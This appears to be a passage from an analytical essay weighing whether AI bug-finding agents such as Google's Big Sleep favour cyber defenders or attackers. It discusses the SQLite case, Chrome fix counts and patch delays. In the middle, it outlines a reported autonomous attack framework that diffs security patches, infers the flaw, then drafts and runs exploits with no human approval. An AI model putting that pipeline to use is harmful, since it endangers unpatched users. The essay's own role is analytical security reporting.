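Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because cheap searching helps attackers too. Defenders must also find and repair flaws faster than attackers find and use them. Joyce's point about ownership is meant to supply this missing premise, but SQLite is a poor example because Google didn't own it. Even on Android, Google's own operating system, the fix took months to arrive.

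### How the story spread

The case seems to have spread mostly through the technology press and Google's later announcements, rather than through official testimony or policy papers. Some retellings made it more dramatic.

Android Central's *Google is doubling down on cybersecurity using AI* reported that Big Sleep had found a flaw "that hackers were already exploiting", but Google had claimed that it acted before anyone could exploit the flaw. If Android Central were right, Google would have been too late, and its claim to a "first" would fail. The mistake is easy to make because Walker's phrase "efforts to exploit a vulnerability in the wild" sounds like it describes an attack in progress.

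Three months after the announcement, SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind's New AI Agent Finds and Fixes Vulnerabilities* used the case to introduce CodeMender, a Google agent that writes fixes. It attributed the story to Google but summarised it in one sentence, in which Big Sleep found the flaw and "thwarted efforts to exploit it in the wild". The summary left out the analysts who spotted the preparations to exploit the flaw and the researcher who ran the agent.

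Google's later claims about Big Sleep were more careful. In its post on CodeMender, Google DeepMind (2025) cited Big Sleep as evidence that AI can find unknown flaws in well-tested software, and argued that people alone would struggle to keep up with the repairs. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) cited Big Sleep and CodeMender as proof that AI "can also be a powerful tool for defenders". That is true, but it is a much smaller claim than Walker's, because AI can be a powerful tool for attackers too.

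Academics have been more interested in the method. Park and Yun call Big Sleep the closest work to their own agent and say it has proved effective on projects including SQLite. Whether any attacker knew about the flaws doesn't matter when the interest is in the method.

### Attackers have agents too

In July 2025 Joyce wrote that defenders were still in the "before times". Google's analysts had seen attackers use AI to write code and phishing emails, but nothing like "an agentic attacker". Joyce fully expected that to change.

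It changed within sixteen months. On 16 November 2026 GTIG reported what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end, as Otto (2026) recounts in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. GTIG calls the system exploit_agent. It connects several AI agents, and it works in four stages:

- It continually compares the code of widely used web software before and after each security fix.
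- It infers from the difference what the flaw was.
- It drafts an exploit.
- It runs the exploit, with no person approving any of the stages.

Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that GTIG found the system on a server its operators had left exposed. Stolen data on the same server suggested that the operators were mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that give an attacker continuing control of a web server. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells. GTIG didn't name a group, but it judged from comments in the code that the operators were Russian speakers.

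Google is also the source for this attack, but it has told the public far more about it than about the one it says it stopped in 2025. The stolen data is also better evidence of a real attack than unspecified "artifacts". Still, exploit_agent worked on web applications, where an exploit can be a single well-chosen request. Its success doesn't show that an agent could turn the SQLite flaw into a working attack on a phone, which would be much harder.

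Google's response is to give defenders a head start. In October 2026 it offered Gemini 4 Carbon, which it promotes for its cybersecurity skills, first to vetted defenders, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*. This should help while the model is ahead of what attackers can get. But some of the models exploit_agent used ran on local machines, and no company can cut off a model that attackers already have a copy of. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used the Chinese model DeepSeek to choose targets, look for exploit tools and start attacks without help. However, the confirmed damage in that campaign came from manual exploitation.

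Another reply is that attackers' agents leave a lot of traces when they run unsupervised, which GTIG thinks makes them easier to detect for now. Better agents could remove this advantage for defenders.

The best reply is that a repair removes a flaw for every attacker, whereas an attacker who finds a flaw gains only that flaw. This isn't decisive, because defenders' agents don't find every flaw. Big Sleep found only one of the two similar bugs in V8. The other remained until Park and Yun's agent found it, and an attacker's agent could have found it first.

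### What attackers learn from a fix

Exploit_agent compares two versions of the same code, as Big Sleep may have done in the SQLite case. Whenever defenders publish a fix, they provide a new version to compare with the old one.

GTIG thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on flaws with published fixes than to search for new ones, because they have less code to examine. Recent cases suggest that attackers can do this quickly. In late August 2026 attackers were exploiting two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut, a system for managing printers. Once the flaws were public, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, another campaign was under way, probably also using AI-built exploits, and it went on to hit hundreds of organisations. However, the quality of such exploits varies. After two flaws in the programming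 language PHP were patched on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work.

This objection is weaker for the SQLite flaw than for most others. If attackers already knew of the flaw, they learned from the published fix only that they had limited time left to use it. Other attackers could learn about the flaw from the fix, but that risk was worth taking to stop the ones who were about to use it.

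An ordinary AI discovery is less favourable to defenders. If an agent finds a flaw that nobody has noticed for ten years, the fix protects everyone who installs it, but it also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can exploit it on machines that haven't been updated. Defenders still gain overall if most people update quickly, since attackers with their own agents might have found the flaw anyway. If updates take months, some users may be worse off than if the agent had found nothing.

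### From a found flaw to a repaired device

Chrome best supports the defenders' argument, because Google both writes the browser and delivers its updates. According to Google's July 2026 account, someone has to find the bug, assess it, fix it and release a new version, and then the user's browser has to restart. Big Sleep had found bugs in V8 and in Chrome's graphics code in 2025. In early 2026 the Chrome team built another system around Google's Gemini model, and the number of bugs found rose sharply.

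SecurityWeek reported that Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. By the end of July, the total for the year was over 1,800. One flaw found that year was 13 years old and let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. Google attributed the surge to AI.

This is much stronger evidence than the SQLite case that AI reduces the effort needed to search for bugs, because it involves hundreds of bugs and a before-and-after comparison, and doesn't depend on guessing what attackers had planned. It also shows that a company can fix bugs at this rate when it controls every step except the restart. But it doesn't show how many attacks Google prevented, because attackers would never have found or used most of those bugs.

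Repairs are harder elsewhere. Google DeepMind wrote in October 2025 that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. In the version that Google sells to customers, developers must review and approve each fix before it enters their code, according to Google Cloud. This is sensible because a bad fix can break a program or add a new flaw, but the number of careful reviewers then limits how quickly fixes can be adopted. A fix in an open-source project must also reach the products that include the code, and the SQLite fix stalled at that stage.

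Markovic (2026) reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that the number of CVEs published each month doubled in 2026, and that half of the flaws AI discovered could let an attacker run code remotely. So administrators have more updates to install, and many of the new ones are urgent. By April 2026 Joyce was also stressing "a very big sense of urgency to patch very quickly" (Mitchell (2026), in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*).

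### What one published success can prove

Google chose to publish the SQLite case, and it would presumably not have announced a failure. The announcement would look the same whether the Big Sleep agent had found the right flaw in its only attempt using clues from GTIG or in just one of thirty such attempts.

One genuine success is enough to show that an agent can help to stop an exploit, however many failures there were, but not that agents usually manage this or that defenders as a group are gaining an advantage over attackers.

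Google keeps a public list of the flaws that Big Sleep has found and disclosed. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reported twenty in programs such as FFmpeg, which processes video, and ImageMagick, which processes pictures. These discoveries make it unlikely that the SQLite find was a fluke. But the list contains only successes, so it can't show how often the agent fails when it has to find one particular flaw in limited time.

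Google also has products to sell, and it published the November 2026 report on automated attacks together with Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a short post that promotes its AI Threat Defense service. This is a reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can check, though it doesn't make the findings false. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on another AI bug-finding system, provides such evidence. The system found a different SQLite flaw, in an optional extension that keeps using a piece of memory after the program has released it. The paper prints the faulty function, explains the mistake and gives a query that triggers it. Nobody has suggested that attackers knew of that flaw, so the paper supports only the claim that AI can find bugs in SQLite, though its evidence for that is strong.

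Google says it also relied on clues from GTIG, and few organisations have anything like GTIG, so few could do the same. Park and Yun add that companies with their own models can afford to run them far more than ordinary users can. One well-informed defender may be enough for shared software such as SQLite, since everyone who uses it gets the same fix, but this doesn't help a hospital whose attackers have found a hole in a program that only the hospital uses. The number of such rescues also depends on how often attackers make mistakes that GTIG notices, and a faster agent won't change that.

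Attack statistics can't settle the question either. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025, according to Otto. The increase doesn't rule out AI giving defenders the advantage, because one month is a small sample and better detection would also raise the count. The figures also leave out exploits that Google foils in time, since Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers exploited it before a public fix existed.

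### Later cases

No later public case of an AI agent stopping a planned exploit seems better documented than this one. The nearest candidate is from May 2026, when GTIG reported that criminals had planned to use a previously unknown flaw against many targets at once. The flaw let someone with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computer systems. GTIG worked with the tool's maker to fix it.

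The evidence of a planned attack is stronger here than in the SQLite case, because GTIG had the exploit, a Python script. The script contained signs that an AI model had helped to write it, including textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. GTIG had "high confidence" that the criminals had used AI to find the flaw and to build the exploit.

On the defenders' side, however, GTIG credited its own "proactive counter discovery" and did not say that an AI agent had found anything. It was also more cautious than Walker about the result, writing only that the discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) noted that the criminals' own errors had probably hindered its use too. Because GTIG named neither the tool nor its maker, outsiders can't trace the fix through public records, as they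 can for SQLite.
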